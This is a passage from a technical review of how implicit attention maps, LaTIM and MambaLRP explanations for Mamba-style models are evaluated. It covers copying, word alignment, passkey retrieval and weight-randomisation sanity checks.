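The implicit attention maps contain information about the copying but are imprecise. On Mamba, their AUC is close to LaTIM's, but only about a fifth of the correct pairs are among their top scores. LaTIM's lead is much larger on Mamba-2, where its ℓ2 version finds 74% of the correct pairs and the implicit attention maps find 39%.

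Negative values may account for part of the difference. The published S6-only map for Mamba has large negative entries, which rank last even if the model relied heavily on those letters. The ℓ2 score can't be negative. Ranking the S6-only weights by absolute value would show how much this matters, but Pitorro and Treviso don't report that ranking.

MambaLRP's low score is harder to interpret. It traces relevance through the entire model, whereas the implicit attention maps come from a layer already known to do the copying. Its AUC is worse than random, although its recall is about the same as that of the maps. This could happen if MambaLRP ranked some correct letters at the top and gave many others negative scores.

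The reference answer is also somewhat uncertain. Pitorro and Treviso chose three positions because the models' maps showed a pattern around the exact match, so the answer depends partly on the maps being tested. Including neighbours makes sense because a model that has just copied the seventh letter must find the eighth. But the vocabulary has only 32 tokens, so every 50-letter string contains repeats, and a single letter can't always identify the right place. A model may therefore need a longer stretch of the string than the reference answer covers.

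### Aligning words in translation

When a model translates a German sentence into English, each English word should depend on the German word it translates. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba and Mamba-2 models with 130 and 370 million parameters on translated talks, and compared the models' implicit attention maps with word alignments. They used one German–English set aligned by hand and two larger sets, one German–English and one French–English, aligned by another program.

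The alignment error rate is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no match. When all the reference links are certain, it equals one minus twice the number of shared links divided by the total number of links in both sets. If a map gives 12 links, the reference has 8 and they share 6, the error rate is 1 − (2 × 6)/(12 + 8) = 0.4.

| Map | Mamba 130M | Mamba 370M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 370M | Range over all three sets |
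|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6-only attention, best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.85 |
| Mamba-Attribution, best layer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.87 |
| LaTIM (ℓ2), best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.35–0.52 |
| LaTIM (ALTI), best layer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38–0.55 |
| MambaLRP, all layers | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – | 0.47–0.68 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit), all layers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.76 |

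The four middle columns show the results for the hand-made alignments. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, LaTIM's ℓ2 version has an error rate at least 0.18 lower than the better of the two implicit attention maps. Its error rate is still close to one half in most of them.

The convolution may explain much of the difference. The S6-only matrix leaves it out, so weight that belongs to one word can appear on the next. Such a shift would barely change a score against an object mask, but it could make most links in a word alignment wrong. LaTIM moves the weight back to the original token, as the full-layer matrix does. Pitorro and Treviso did not test the full-layer matrix, so these results show the weakness of S6-only maps, not of implicit attention in general.

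The "best layer" scores are optimistic if, as the label suggests, Pitorro and Treviso selected the layer using the reference alignments. Someone explaining a new sentence would have to choose the layer in advance. MambaLRP combines all layers, so it doesn't benefit from this selection, but it still has a lower error rate than both implicit attention maps in all six of its comparisons. Its result on copying was the opposite, so neither task alone reliably shows how well the method works.

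### Finding a hidden passkey

In the retrieval test, a long text contains several numbers, each with a name, and the model has to give the number for one name. Pitorro and Treviso published one case where a Mamba-2 model gave the wrong number. LaTIM highlighted both the correct number and the one the model gave, while the implicit attention map highlighted words such as "determined" and "mentioned". Pitorro and Treviso call these words misleading, but they give no score for the maps. One failed answer also doesn't show which tokens the model used.

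The LaTIM maps suggested that the model favours the first number in the text, and its accuracy, measured without any map, supports this. Across 1,000 texts with two numbers, the 370-million-parameter model answered correctly 65.4% of the time when the right number came first and 47.3% when it came second.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a similar test, called a needle in a haystack. They hid a single passkey among repeated sentences such as "The grass is green", at eleven depths in texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They then had a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model complete the phrase "The passkey is". Their score, explanation-based retrieval accuracy, measures how well the positions of the map's two highest-ranked tokens match the passkey's position. They used two tokens because the token just before the answer usually ranked first and the passkey second.

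The MambaLRP paper reports that the method accurately located the passkey. This result is meaningful because choosing two tokens at random from 2,048 would almost never locate it. The paper does not include this test for implicit attention maps, so the result gives no evidence about how those maps would perform.

One text contained both the passkey, 6300, and the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model produced the right number, but MambaLRP highlighted the room number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the model found the right answer in the wrong place, but the map could also be wrong. Changing the room number to 6400 and running the model again would help distinguish these explanations, but they do not report this experiment.

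### The expected route

All these tests assume that a model which answers correctly used the expected part of the input. This assumption can fail, as in the room number example, where a faithful map would lose points for marking the number the model used. In translation, the model may predict an English word largely from the English words before it, which the alignment doesn't count. Even in copying, the vector at a source position in the fourth layer may already contain information from other letters, so a map of that layer can correctly point to a position that doesn't hold the expected letter.

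The opposite error is also possible, because a map can highlight the expected tokens without explaining the model. A program that highlights every earlier copy of the answer would find the passkey in most of these texts without using Mamba. Automatic alignment software would also do very well on the translation test. The tests are most informative when a method has to use the model's internal quantities, as all the methods above do, but even then some of a map's structure may come from the input or the architecture.

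In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger, causal test. They set entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero and measured the change in Mamba's probability of completing a known fact correctly. Zeroing these entries may not fully block a token's information, because the convolution also carries it to the next three positions, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out.

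### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a map depends on what the model learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compares the new maps with the originals. A map that barely changes cannot be explaining what the model learned. The second compares the original maps with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

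Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

With gradient times input, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. The outline appears because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which carries the picture's shapes into the map. MambaLRP ends with the same multiplication, so its maps could also look convincing for this reason.

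No one appears to have published a weight-randomisation test for implicit attention maps of Mamba or RWKV. Results for other networks vary. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps for a small DeiT transformer lost their structure as the weights became random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that maps from one form of relevance propagation on a convolutional network still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the original maps when all the weights were random.

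The missing test matters because some structure in an implicit attention map may not depend on training. Even with random weights, a recurrence that forgets gives more weight to nearby tokens. When [CLS] is in the middle of the sequence, the nearest patches are in the two middle rows of the image, where photographers often place the subject. An untrained Vision Mamba might therefore produce a map that covers part of the object, so its segmentation score would be a useful baseline for the trained model.

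Passing these checks would not show that a map is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls them necessary but not sufficient, and a map of random noise that changed with every set of weights would pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can also fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, so failure is not always conclusive.

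The choice of task can also change whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained one model to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in the same images, which each contained several objects. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks.

This design would also work for Mamba and RWKV. One model could learn to copy a string forwards and another to copy it backwards. Just after the separator, both would have read the same input, but the forward model would have to output the string's first letter and the backward model its last. A map that didn't depend on the model would be the same for both, so it couldn't be correct for both.
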